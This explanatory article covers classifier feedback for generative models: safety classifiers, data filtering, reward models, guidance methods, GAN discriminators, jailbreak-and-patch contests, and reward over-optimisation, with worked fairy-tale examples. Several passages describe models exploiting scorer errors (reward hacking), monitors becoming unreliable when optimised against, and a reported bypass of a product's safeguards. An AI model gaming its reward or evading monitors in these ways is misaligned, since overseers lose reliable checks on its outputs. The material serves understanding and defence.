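# Classifier Feedback for Generative Models and the Arms Race over Guardrails

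## Generators, classifiers and guardrails

Classifier feedback means using one machine-learning model to judge another model's output, so that the judgement can change the second model's behaviour. Developers of chatbots and image generators rely on it to make outputs more useful and to keep out unwanted material, such as instructions for building weapons. People label the judging model's examples, write the rules it learns from and look for the cases it gets wrong. A guardrail is any mechanism, trained into a model or placed around it, meant to prevent unwanted output. Many guardrails are classifiers or were trained using one.

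A generator is a model that produces text, images or other content. Given a prompt *x*, it assigns a probability *p(y | x)* to every possible output *y* and answers by drawing from that probability distribution. For example, after the words "see you", a phone's predictive keyboard might give "tomorrow" a probability of 0.4, "soon" 0.3, and spread the remaining 0.3 over thousands of other words. The language model behind a chatbot assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and draws one after another until the reply is complete, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. An output the developer never wants usually keeps some small probability, so a popular service that draws from the distribution millions of times a day can still produce it.

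A classifier takes an input and returns the probability that it belongs to some category. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses an email spam filter to explain how that probability becomes a decision. Suppose the filter gives one email a score of 0.99 and another a score of 0.51. It acts on any email that scores above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.5 sends both emails to the spam folder, while 0.95 sends only the first. With either threshold, the filter can still send a legitimate email to the spam folder or let spam through.

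| | The email is spam | The email is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Score above the threshold** | True positive: spam goes to the spam folder | False positive: a legitimate email goes to the spam folder |
| **Score below the threshold** | False negative: spam reaches the inbox | True negative: a legitimate email reaches the inbox |

For a guardrail, a false positive is harmless content that the classifier blocks or flags, and a false negative is unwanted content that it lets through. Raising the threshold generally produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

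Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand will raise about 1,000 false alarms. More than nine in ten of its flags will be mistakes, even though it classifies about 99.9% of all requests correctly.

A classifier that produces no false positives in testing can still flag harmless conversations in use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. On several hundred artificial prompts, it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones with no false positives, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher proportion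 than in real traffic. Once in use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations, including some about news from the Middle East. Anthropic still judged that it performed well, and a further step that reviews several flagged conversations together recognised those about the news as harmless.

### Four places where a classifier can act

A developer can use a classifier to choose training data, to score outputs during training, to guide the generator while it composes an answer, and to check a finished input or output before it passes through the system. A hypothetical request shows how these uses differ. A user asks a chatbot which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Nearly everyone who asks this wants to avoid an accident, but the topic is close to that of deliberately producing toxic gas.

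Before training the generator, the developer runs a data filter, a classifier that scores the collected documents, and removes those that score above a threshold. A manual for producing poison gas would score high and be removed, but a safety leaflet about bleach would score low enough to stay in, so the generator could still learn the safety warning.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the full data and one on the filtered data, and gave both a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Filtering lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removes a third of the margin above guessing, and the researchers found no significant drop on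 their tests of harmless abilities. Because the unfiltered model was not far above chance, the experiment is better evidence that filtering can be selective than that it removes a great deal of hazardous knowledge. The classifier that did best on the team's artificial test documents made the filter worse when added as a second step, possibly because real training documents differ from artificial ones.

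Filters can also remove single tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested this method on medical content. For models of 1.8 billion parameters, the researchers measured a 7,000-fold compute slowdown in medicine, meaning that a filtered model would need thousands of times more computation to reach a given level in the subject. The effect grew with model size.

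During training, a scorer rates the generator's own outputs. The scorer is usually a reward model, which is trained on human judgements. Labellers see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choice. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), most reward models are first trained this way, as classifiers between a chosen and a rejected answer, and then return a single number for each piece of text. For questions like the one about cleaning products, labellers might rank an answer that names the dangerous combinations and explains first aid above a flat refusal, and put last an answer that dwells on how to make more gas. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce answers that score well (the next section gives the mathematics).

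The discriminator, an older idea related to the reward model, is a classifier trained to tell a generator's outputs from real or preferred examples. It became widely known through the generative adversarial networks that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In these networks, the generator and discriminator train together, and the generator learns to produce outputs that the discriminator misclassifies as real.

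In step-by-step guidance, the classifier scores an output while it is still incomplete, and the system uses the score to make some continuations more likely and others less. A step in text may be one token. In diffusion image generators, which start from random noise and gradually remove it, a step is one round of noise removal. If the reply about cleaning products could continue with either ventilation or quantities of gas, guidance would shift probability towards ventilation. The effect lasts only for that reply, because guidance doesn't change the generator's parameters.

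Blocking is the simplest use and the most like a spam filter. The classifier reads what the user sent, or what the generator wrote, and the system stops anything that scores above the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the classifier first assesses the prompt alone, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the generator produces them, each time together with the prompt. To save computation, a lightweight classifier screens everything first. In one configuration, it passed about a tenth of the traffic to a more accurate classifier, which made the decision. The question about cleaning products would probably go through. If the user then asked how to make larger amounts of gas, the score would rise and the system could cut the reply off partway. A blocked request can still get an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable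 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that sends blocked biology requests from the Fable 5 model to a less capable model, which answers instead.

### Inside the model and around it

Data filtering and reward-model training change the generator itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters" and distinguishes them from external safeguards, which monitor and control a system in use. Blocking is external in this sense, and so is guidance, which acts on the output without changing the parameters.

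Two Anthropic products show how much can depend on the safeguards outside the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released on 9 June 2026, share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a retrained classifier. Anthropic did not mention a new generator, and retraining a classifier takes weeks.

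A guardrail trained into a model is present wherever the model is used, but correcting it requires more training, which can disturb other behaviour. The trained behaviour also may not carry over to situations the training did not cover. A classifier outside the model protects only where someone runs it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can leave out the classifier and can also remove the trained refusals more easily than in a closed model.

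Most large developers therefore use both. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth, meaning that if one safeguard fails, another may still hold. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same requests. Two layers that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their misses were unrelated. But a skilled attacker looks for requests that both will miss. The report cites research in which attacks designed against each layer in turn defeated several at once.

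### Labellers, red-teamers and policy writers

A classifier's standard for "harmful" or "better" comes from people, including labellers who judge examples. Sometimes the labellers are specialists, as in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), whose data filter learned from 10,000 expert-annotated examples. More often they are contract workers following a set of instructions, and their judgements vary. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in training a language model on human choices, the researchers gave hired labellers written guidance and about 100 worked comparisons. When picking the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time when judging sentiment and 46% when judging summaries, where chance would give 25%. Some of that gap is due to carelessness or misunderstanding,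 but the disagreement among the researchers themselves suggests that many of the questions had no single right answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more systematic fault, which is that a labeller may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. A reward model trained on such labels will learn the same preference for confidence.

Red-teamers try to make the system fail so that the developer can correct the failure. They find cases that the current guardrail gets wrong and that ordinary use might take a long time to reveal. Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system with more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

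Policy writers decide what the classifier should count as unwanted. Their document, which several developers call a constitution, has to describe both what to block and what to allow. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guardrail classifier with public weights, each rule states the behaviour to block and the legitimate uses to preserve, such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims. A list of forbidden topics would not be enough, because requests about a topic like self-harm or cyber abuse can be unwanted or legitimate. The wording matters a good deal. When Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier in the summer of 2026 and retrained the classifier on new data, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests.

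NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models, then drew up a list of warning signs that they could share without revealing classified information. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams used the list to build a nuclear classifier, and the NNSA checked its scores against the correct labels for the test prompts.

### Two contests called an arms race

Writers on this subject use "arms race" for two different contests. One takes place inside the developer's training process, between a generator and the classifier that scores it. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, which improves the generator when the score agrees with what the developer wants. But it just as readily reinforces outputs that the classifier scores highly by mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warned of this danger in 2019, saying that its models had an incentive to exploit quirks of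 the labelling process.

In the other contest, some outside users look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model to produce what the developer's guardrails should prevent. When the developer learns of a jailbreak, it issues a patch, a change to the guardrail in response to a known failure, and users look for another jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a "cat and mouse" game and attributes it to the fact that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it.

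During training, the developer controls both the generator and the classifier, and can stop the run, replace the classifier or limit how much the generator changes. Against outside users, the developer controls only the defense, and attackers choose when and how to attack. The training process also receives an exact score for each output it tries, while an attacker may learn only whether a request went through. A classifier's success in one setting is therefore weak evidence about how it will do in the other. For example, a filter that resists skilled attackers for weeks might still fail quickly as a training signal.

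Neither contest requires a model to have intentions. A training algorithm adjusts parameters in whatever direction raises the score, much as resistant bacteria spread under an antibiotic without planning to. When researchers write that a generator "fools" or "exploits" a classifier, the words can be shorthand for the result of that adjustment. In jailbreaking, the attacker has intentions, but the model only has to return an output for a prompt.

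A developer who already uses a classifier to block harmful outputs may be tempted to train the generator on the classifier's scores as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which monitoring became unreliable once developers optimised a system on the monitor's scores. The generator may drift towards harmful outputs that the classifier misses, and the same classifier would then fail to block them before they reach the user.

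## How a classifier's score steers a generator

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives an exact way to combine a generator with a classifier. Take the prompt as fixed, and let *x* now stand for an output and *y* for a property that the developer wants, such as being safe for children. The rule is then

*p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x)*

Here *p(x)* is the generator's probability for the output, *p(y | x)* is the classifier's probability that the output has the property, and *p(x | y)* is the distribution the developer wants to sample from. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of all the products makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

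Suppose a generator is finishing a fairy tale about a dragon and can end it in only three ways. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to a bloody battle, 0.3 to a truce and 0.1 to a feast. A classifier gives these endings "safe" scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.12, 0.27 and 0.095, and dividing these products by their sum, 0.485, gives the second row of the table. The developer can increase the classifier's influence by raising its scores to a power, called the strength, so a strength of 2 squares them.

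| | Battle | Truce | Feast | Average "safe" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Generator alone** | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| **Reweighted, strength 1** | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| **Reweighted, strength 2** | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

Reweighting makes the battle unlikely but still possible. The base probabilities also matter: the feast has the highest safe score, but the truce is the most likely ending because the generator originally gave it three times the feast's probability. The feast would overtake the truce only at a strength of about 20, and at that strength a difference of 0.05 between two scores decides the result, even if that difference is a classifier error.

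A real generator has too many possible outputs to list and reweight, so developers use methods that produce the same distribution, or one close to it, without listing every output.

### Drawing several outputs and keeping the best

Rejection sampling is the simplest of these methods. The system draws an ending, keeps it with a probability equal to its safe score, and otherwise discards it and draws again. In 100 draws, the system draws the battle about 60 times and keeps it about 12 times. It keeps the truce about 27 times and the feast nine or ten times. These counts are proportional to the products from Bayes' rule, so the kept endings follow the reweighted distribution exactly.

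The drawback is wasted drafts. The fairy tale needs about two drafts per finished story, but if only one output in 10,000 had the property, the system would need about 10,000. This inefficiency was one reason Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, looked for a way to steer text while the generator writes it.

Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* outputs, with *n* fixed in advance, and keeps the one with the highest score. With *n* = 2, the tale ends in battle only if both draws are battles, which has a probability of 0.36. The probability is 0.45 for the truce and 0.19 for the feast. With *n* = 4, the probability of a battle falls to 0.13. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so the results would be the same if the feast had scored 0.91 instead of 0.95. Best-of-*n* therefore only approximates Bayes' rule.

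How far has such a procedure moved the generator from where it started? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution *π* and a base distribution *π₀* it is

*KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · log[π(x) / π₀(x)]*

with the sum running over all outputs. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as *π* puts more probability on outputs that *π₀* makes rare.

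For best-of-*n*, researchers often give the divergence as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. This comes to 0.19 for two draws, 0.64 for four and 1.84 for 16, so each further gain in divergence takes many more draws. The proofs in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) imply that the formula is an upper bound and not always the exact value. In the fairy tale example, two draws often produce the same ending, which leaves nothing to choose between, so the true divergence for *n* = 2 is only 0.12. For long texts, where two drafts are almost never identical, the formula should be close.

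Choosing among drafts works only if the generator sometimes produces a good one. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, found that ranking the drafts of an unmodified language model worked moderately well for some properties and poorly for others.

### Guiding an image out of noise

To guide a diffusion model, start by taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule, which turns the multiplication into addition:

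*log p(x | y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x) + constant*

The constant comes from dividing by the sum over all outputs, which is the part nobody can compute for images. But a diffusion model needs only the gradient, meaning the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the probability fastest. The constant does not change with the pixels, so its gradient is zero and it drops out:

*∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)*

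The diffusion model already supplies *∇ log p(x)*, and the classifier supplies the rest. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, turned this sum into a practical method called classifier guidance. Each step goes as follows:

1. The diffusion model looks at the current noisy image *xₜ* and predicts a mean *μ* and a variance *Σ* for a slightly cleaner one.
2. The classifier estimates the probability that the image belongs to the wanted class, and the system computes the gradient of that probability's logarithm.
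3. The system shifts the mean to *μ + sΣ∇ log p(y | xₜ)* and draws the cleaner image from around the new mean.

The classifier has to train on noisy images because its inputs in the early steps are mostly noise. *s* is the strength from the fairy-tale example, since multiplying the gradient by *s* has the same effect as raising *p(y | x)* to the power *s*.

Dhariwal and Nichol's first experiments needed a strength well above 1, the value that should be enough in theory. They used a classifier to steer a model trained without class labels toward particular classes, such as Pembroke Welsh corgis. At strength 1, the classifier gave the images a probability of around 50% of belonging to the intended class, but they didn't look like it. Raising the strength brought that probability close to 100%, and at strength 10 the images were recognisably corgis. The need for the extra strength suggests that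 the classifier's probabilities for noisy images were quite inaccurate.

Stronger guidance reduces variety. Dhariwal and Nichol measured this on a model that was given the class labels, using precision (roughly, the share of generated images that could pass for real ones) and recall (the share of the real images' variety that the model covers). Without guidance, precision was 0.69 and recall was 0.63. Strength 1 changed these to 0.82 and 0.52, and strength 10 changed them to 0.88 and 0.32. A combined measure of quality and variety was best at strength 1, but the right setting depends on how much variety the developer is willing to lose.

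Guidance by gradient also resembles a known attack on classifiers, in which an attacker adjusts an image's pixels until the classifier gives the wrong answer. Dhariwal and Nichol, however, reported that they could increase the guidance strength tenfold without producing images that merely fooled the classifier. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out the resemblance to an attack and describes a method that needs no separate classifier. The researchers trained a diffusion model both with and without the class label and mixed its two predictions. By Bayes' rule, the difference between those predictions serves as the classifier's gradient.

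### Steering text one token at a time

Text does not allow small adjustments of this kind, because a word such as "dragon" can only be kept or replaced. PPLM, a method from Dathathri and colleagues, instead adjusts the generator's activations, the internal numbers that represent the text so far. A small classifier estimates from the activations whether the text will have the desired property. Before each new token, the system shifts the activations along the classifier's gradient, usually three to ten times, then recomputes the token probabilities and samples the next token. Setting the size of the shifts to zero restores the original model.

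The classifier can be tiny. For a property such as positive sentiment, it had about 1,000 parameters, while the language model it steered had 345 million. For a topic such as science, a list of words was enough. The researchers also ran the method in reverse, following a toxicity classifier's gradient downwards to make abusive text less likely. But following the classifier's gradient alone soon produces text that no longer reads like language. PPLM therefore adds a KL penalty, which grows as the steered token probabilities move away from the original ones, and blends the two distributions before sampling each token.

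Yang and Klein's method, FUDGE, leaves the activations alone and applies Bayes' rule directly to the next token:

*p(next token | text so far, y) ∝ p(next token | text so far) · p(y | text so far and next token)*

The generator supplies the first factor, and a classifier supplies the other by estimating, for each candidate token, whether the finished text will have the property. If the text should be formal, for instance, the probabilities might shift from "want" towards "prefer". To train the classifier, the researchers cut example texts off at every point and gave each fragment the label of the complete text. At each step the system scores only the generator's 200 most likely tokens, which reduces computation.

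Predicting the finished text matters when earlier words have to prepare for the ending. Yang and Klein gave a model the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and asked it to write the second. The new line had to rhyme, keep to ten syllables in iambic metre and end a sentence. One first line ended in "fear", and the model could have written "clear" after seven syllables of its reply. It wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

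FUDGE succeeded on 44% of the lines in an automatic check of the three requirements. The unsteered model and PPLM both scored zero, and a version of the model fine-tuned for the task reached 21%. Shakespeare's own lines scored only 45%, which suggests the check was narrow. The classifiers had learned from ten million samples of the model's ordinary writing, which contained almost no correct couplets. Steering lowered a grammar score from 0.52 to 0.44. It also can't guarantee that any single output will meet the requirements, because the classifiers only estimate how a text will turn out.

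GeDi, a method from 2020, classifies text using separate language models trained to write with a given property, according to Yang and Klein. If such a model gives a token a much higher probability when writing politely than when writing rudely, Bayes' rule converts the ratio of the two probabilities into a probability that the text is polite.

### Turning human choices into a reward

All of these methods use the score again for every output. A developer can instead train the generator on the score once, then sample from it as usual. In that case, the score usually comes from a reward model trained on human choices.

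Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each answer *x* has a reward *r(x)*, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

*P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)*

With equal rewards the probability is 0.5, and a lead of 2 for answer A makes it 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs that people have judged:

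*loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))*

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer's reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's and 2.13 if it is 2 lower, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. When people disagree, the reward gap reflects how they split. If six in ten prefer answer A, the loss is lowest when A's reward is about 0.4 higher than the other answer's.

Adding 100 to every reward would not change the formula's result, because it uses only the differences between rewards. A reward of 3 has no meaning by itself, unlike a spam score of 0.99, so a developer cannot simply block outputs whose reward falls below a threshold. Where answers are right or wrong, an ordinary classifier can supply the reward instead. The reward model in *Cooper* (2025) takes a question, a reference answer and the generator's answer, and returns the probability that the generator's answer is correct.

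*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) credits three studies from 2017 to 2022 with establishing a single learned score for a finished response as a training signal. In that period people chose between the answers, and collecting tens of thousands of their comparisons is slow and expensive. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a language model makes some of the choices. The labelling model is given a prompt, two answers and a written principle, for example that an answer should not help with a crime, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. The reward model then learns from these choices as it would from human ones. Anthropic kept human choices for judging helpfulness and used the AI-generated ones for harmlessness. People still write the principles, but they no longer see most of the cases, so if the labelling model misapplies a principle,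 it can produce thousands of labels with the same fault.

### What the penalty does

A generator trained only to raise its reward would end up giving whichever answer scores highest, again and again. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty. With *π₀* as the generator before this training and *π* as the generator afterwards, the aim is to maximise

*average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)*

where *β* sets the price of moving away from the starting point. This problem has an exact solution:

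*π\*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β)*

To see why, let *Z* be the sum of *π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)* over all outputs. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities in *π\** add up to 1. Rewriting the objective in terms of *π\** gives *β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)*. Training cannot change *Z*, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when *π* equals *π\**.

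The solution matches the fairy-tale calculation if the reward is the logarithm of the safe score, because *exp(r(x)/β)* is then the safe score raised to the power 1/*β*. A *β* of 1 gives the strength-1 row of the table, where the battle has probability 0.25, and a *β* of 0.5 gives the strength-2 row, where it has probability 0.07. A very large *β* leaves the generator almost unchanged. As *β* approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the feast, the ending with the highest score.

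Training only approximates this solution. In GRPO, a common training method, the generator writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Repeating this over many prompts moves the generator towards *π\**, but isn't guaranteed to reach it.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty on a story-writing model. They first trained the model on human stories, then rewarded it whenever a language-model judge preferred its story to a human one, with *β* set to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. A stronger penalty kept the stories closer to human writing but limited the gain in reward, and no setting came as close to human writing as training with a discriminator did. The paper's explanation is that the penalty compares probabilities token by token, while tone and structure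 are properties of the whole story, so a story can use ordinary words at every step and still go wrong overall.

### A scorer that trains with the generator

The reward model usually stays fixed while the generator learns. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the discriminator keeps learning too. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, put the training of both models into one objective. In it, *G(z)* is the output that the generator makes from random noise *z*, and *D(x)* is the discriminator's probability that *x* came from the real data:

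*min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]*

*E* is an average over real examples *x* in the left term and over noise in the right term. The discriminator raises the total by scoring real examples high and generated ones low, and the generator lowers it by producing outputs that score high.

For any given generator, the best possible discriminator is

*D\*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))*

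where *p_data* is how often an output occurs among real examples and *p_G* how often the generator produces it. Suppose human authors end the dragon story with a battle 20% of the time, a truce 50% and a feast 30%. The generator's own probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the best discriminator gives the battle 0.25, the truce 0.625 and the feast 0.75. Converting each of these into odds, *D/(1 − D)*, and multiplying by the generator's probabilities gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which is the human distribution. A perfect discriminator therefore contains all the information needed to correct the generator.

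A fixed safety classifier still gives the feast 0.95 even if every story ends in one. A co-trained discriminator would lower its score as feasts became common. If the generator wrote feasts 60% of the time, the best discriminator would give them 0.33, and training would start to make them less frequent. Once the generator matches the human authors, every ending scores 0.5 and training no longer favors any of them. Unlike the safety classifier, the discriminator rewards variety as well as quality.

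In practice, neither the discriminator nor the generator is ever perfect. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one training step for the discriminator with one for the generator. They warned that if the generator trains too far ahead of the discriminator, it can collapse into producing much the same output every time.

The discriminator's score is a poor general measure of quality because it depends on what the generator currently produces. *GLARE* (2026), whose method trains a language model against a discriminator, cautions against treating the score as such a measure. A mediocre output can score well simply because the generator has so far produced too few like it.

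GANs and reward models are closely connected mathematically. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Finn and colleagues showed in 2016 that learning a reward from an expert's behaviour can take the form of a GAN. They built the reward into the discriminator, so training the discriminator to tell the expert's actions from the generator's also trained the reward.

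### Language models trained against a discriminator

Researchers applied this idea to small language models from about 2018, and since 2025 several groups have used it on larger ones. Ye, Dong, Chi and colleagues did so in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025). They used a discriminator to make a small "student" model answer more like a large "teacher", OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. They could see the teacher's answers but not its probabilities. The usual approach then is imitation, in which the student trains directly on the teacher's text and never gets feedback on its own answers.

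The student first learned to imitate the answers of its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, to about 200,000 prompts. During this single pass through the data, the discriminator learned to tell the two models' answers apart. In two further passes, the student generated eight answers to each prompt. The discriminator trained with the Bradley–Terry loss to score the teacher's answer above the student's, and the student trained with GRPO to raise the discriminator's scores for its answers.

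Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then compared answers to 500 new prompts with its own reference answers, on a scale where 50 means equal quality. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after imitation alone and 52.1 after training against the discriminator. The teacher scored 51.7. On 500 prompts from another source, imitation lowered the student's score from 49.1 to 48.2, and training against the discriminator raised it to 50.4.

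These gains may be overstated because the researchers picked the version of each model with the highest GPT-4o score. The best student's answers also averaged 439 tokens, a third longer than the teacher's, and language models used as judges often favour longer answers, so length may explain part of the improvement. Human judges preferred the new students more than half the time in almost all the comparisons, but people can favour length too.

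The experiment more clearly supports continuing to train the discriminator. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student's answers began to grow longer after about 300 steps, reaching up to 1,300 tokens, because the student had learned to exploit a weakness in the discriminator. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. A larger discriminator did not help, and skipping the discriminator's preliminary training left a 7-billion-parameter student slightly worse than one trained by plain imitation. The score seems to be most useful when the student and discriminator are evenly matched.

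In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) showed that an optimal discriminator of this kind scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. When that score is used in the formula for *π\**, with *β* at 1 and the current student as the starting point, the student's probability cancels out, leaving exactly the teacher's distribution. A smaller *β* overshoots, so an answer that the teacher merely gives more often than the student does becomes almost the only answer. Retraining the discriminator corrects this, because the score for that answer falls as the student starts to give it too often.

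Ma and colleagues also repeated the comparison with imitation, using three other language models as judges. For a 7-billion-parameter student from the Qwen family, Ye and colleagues had found that the discriminator's average advantage was about 1.6 points over four sets of prompts. In the repeat, it was 0.5, 0.1 or 1.9 points, depending on the judge. For a student from the Llama family, the advantage was at least as large as in the original under every judge. The method probably beats imitation, but by an amount that varies with the student and the judge.

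A discriminator that keeps training can also forget what it learned earlier. If the student switches for a while from inventing facts to refusing to answer, the discriminator trains only on refusals and may lose its ability to detect invented facts, which the student could then produce again. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with comparisons from the preceding steps. This raised the average scores by a further 1.0 to 2.0 points without extra discriminator training.

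Damani and colleagues used human writing in place of a teacher. A story's reward is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote it, or zero if the language-model judge doesn't prefer the story to a human one. The share of stories that beat a human story rose from 2% to 22%, according to a stronger judge than the one used in training. Training on the judge alone scored slightly higher, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about a tenth of the human ones.

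The discriminator in this experiment received short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. When the researchers gave it the full text instead, it relied heavily on length to distinguish human-written stories from generated ones, and during training the generator's stories swung between long and short.

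## How generators exploit a classifier's errors

Every learned scorer makes errors like the discriminator's reliance on length. If training continues long enough, true quality can fall while the score still rises. This is over-optimisation, which many researchers also call reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

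Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones of the same kind. Developers catch overfitting by holding back some examples for a test. The same test can miss over-optimisation, because the classifier makes the same mistakes on new prompts and still gives the generator's answers high scores. To detect it, people or a better scorer from outside the training process must judge the answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure is the score on a limited set of examples.

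### One mistake in the fairy tale

Suppose the dragon story has a fourth possible ending, in which the dragon cheerfully teaches the village children to play with matches. The generator writes this ending once in a thousand stories, so the battle's probability drops from 0.6 to 0.599. The ending is plainly unsafe for children, but the classifier gives it a "safe" score of 0.999 because of its cheerful tone.

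At a strength of 2, the mistake has little effect. Multiplying each base probability by the square of its score gives 0.024 for the battle, 0.243 for the truce, 0.090 for the feast and 0.001 for the matches. These sum to 0.358, so the matches ending has a probability of about 0.3%.

At high strengths, its main rival is the feast, which starts out 100 times more likely. Each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of matches against feast by 0.999/0.95, or about 1.052. The two endings are equally likely when

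*(0.999 / 0.95)ˢ = 100, so s = log 100 / log(0.999 / 0.95) ≈ 4.605 / 0.0503 ≈ 92*

Above that strength, the matches ending is the most likely of the four. The last row of the table uses a true score of 0 for that ending and the classifier's scores for the other three, on the assumption that those scores are correct.

| Strength | 0 | 2 | 15 | 50 | 92 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of the matches ending** | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.996 |
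| **Average score from the classifier** | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| **Average true score** | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.004 |

True safety peaks at a strength of about 15 and then collapses, but the classifier's score keeps improving steadily, so a developer who watched only the score would miss the collapse.

Best-of-*n* sampling runs into the same mistake because it picks the matches ending whenever one of the drafts contains it. That happens 1.6% of the time with 16 drafts and 63% of the time with 1,000. The ending is rare enough that someone who read 500 stories from the original generator would have a 61% chance of never seeing it, so the classifier's training data might well contain no example of it.

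### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers had often seen over-optimisation before 2022, but measuring it carefully would have required a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" scorer, in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They used those labels to train smaller "proxy" scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a generator against each proxy, by best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold scorer.

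The gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas describe its change from the starting point, with *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator:

*best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)*

*reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)*

The constant *α* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *β* sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola with its peak at *d = α/2β*. At twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence, the gain is zero. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d = exp(α/β − 1)*. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000.

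As the proxies got larger, *β* declined smoothly and gold scores improved overall. More labels helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but it didn't over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

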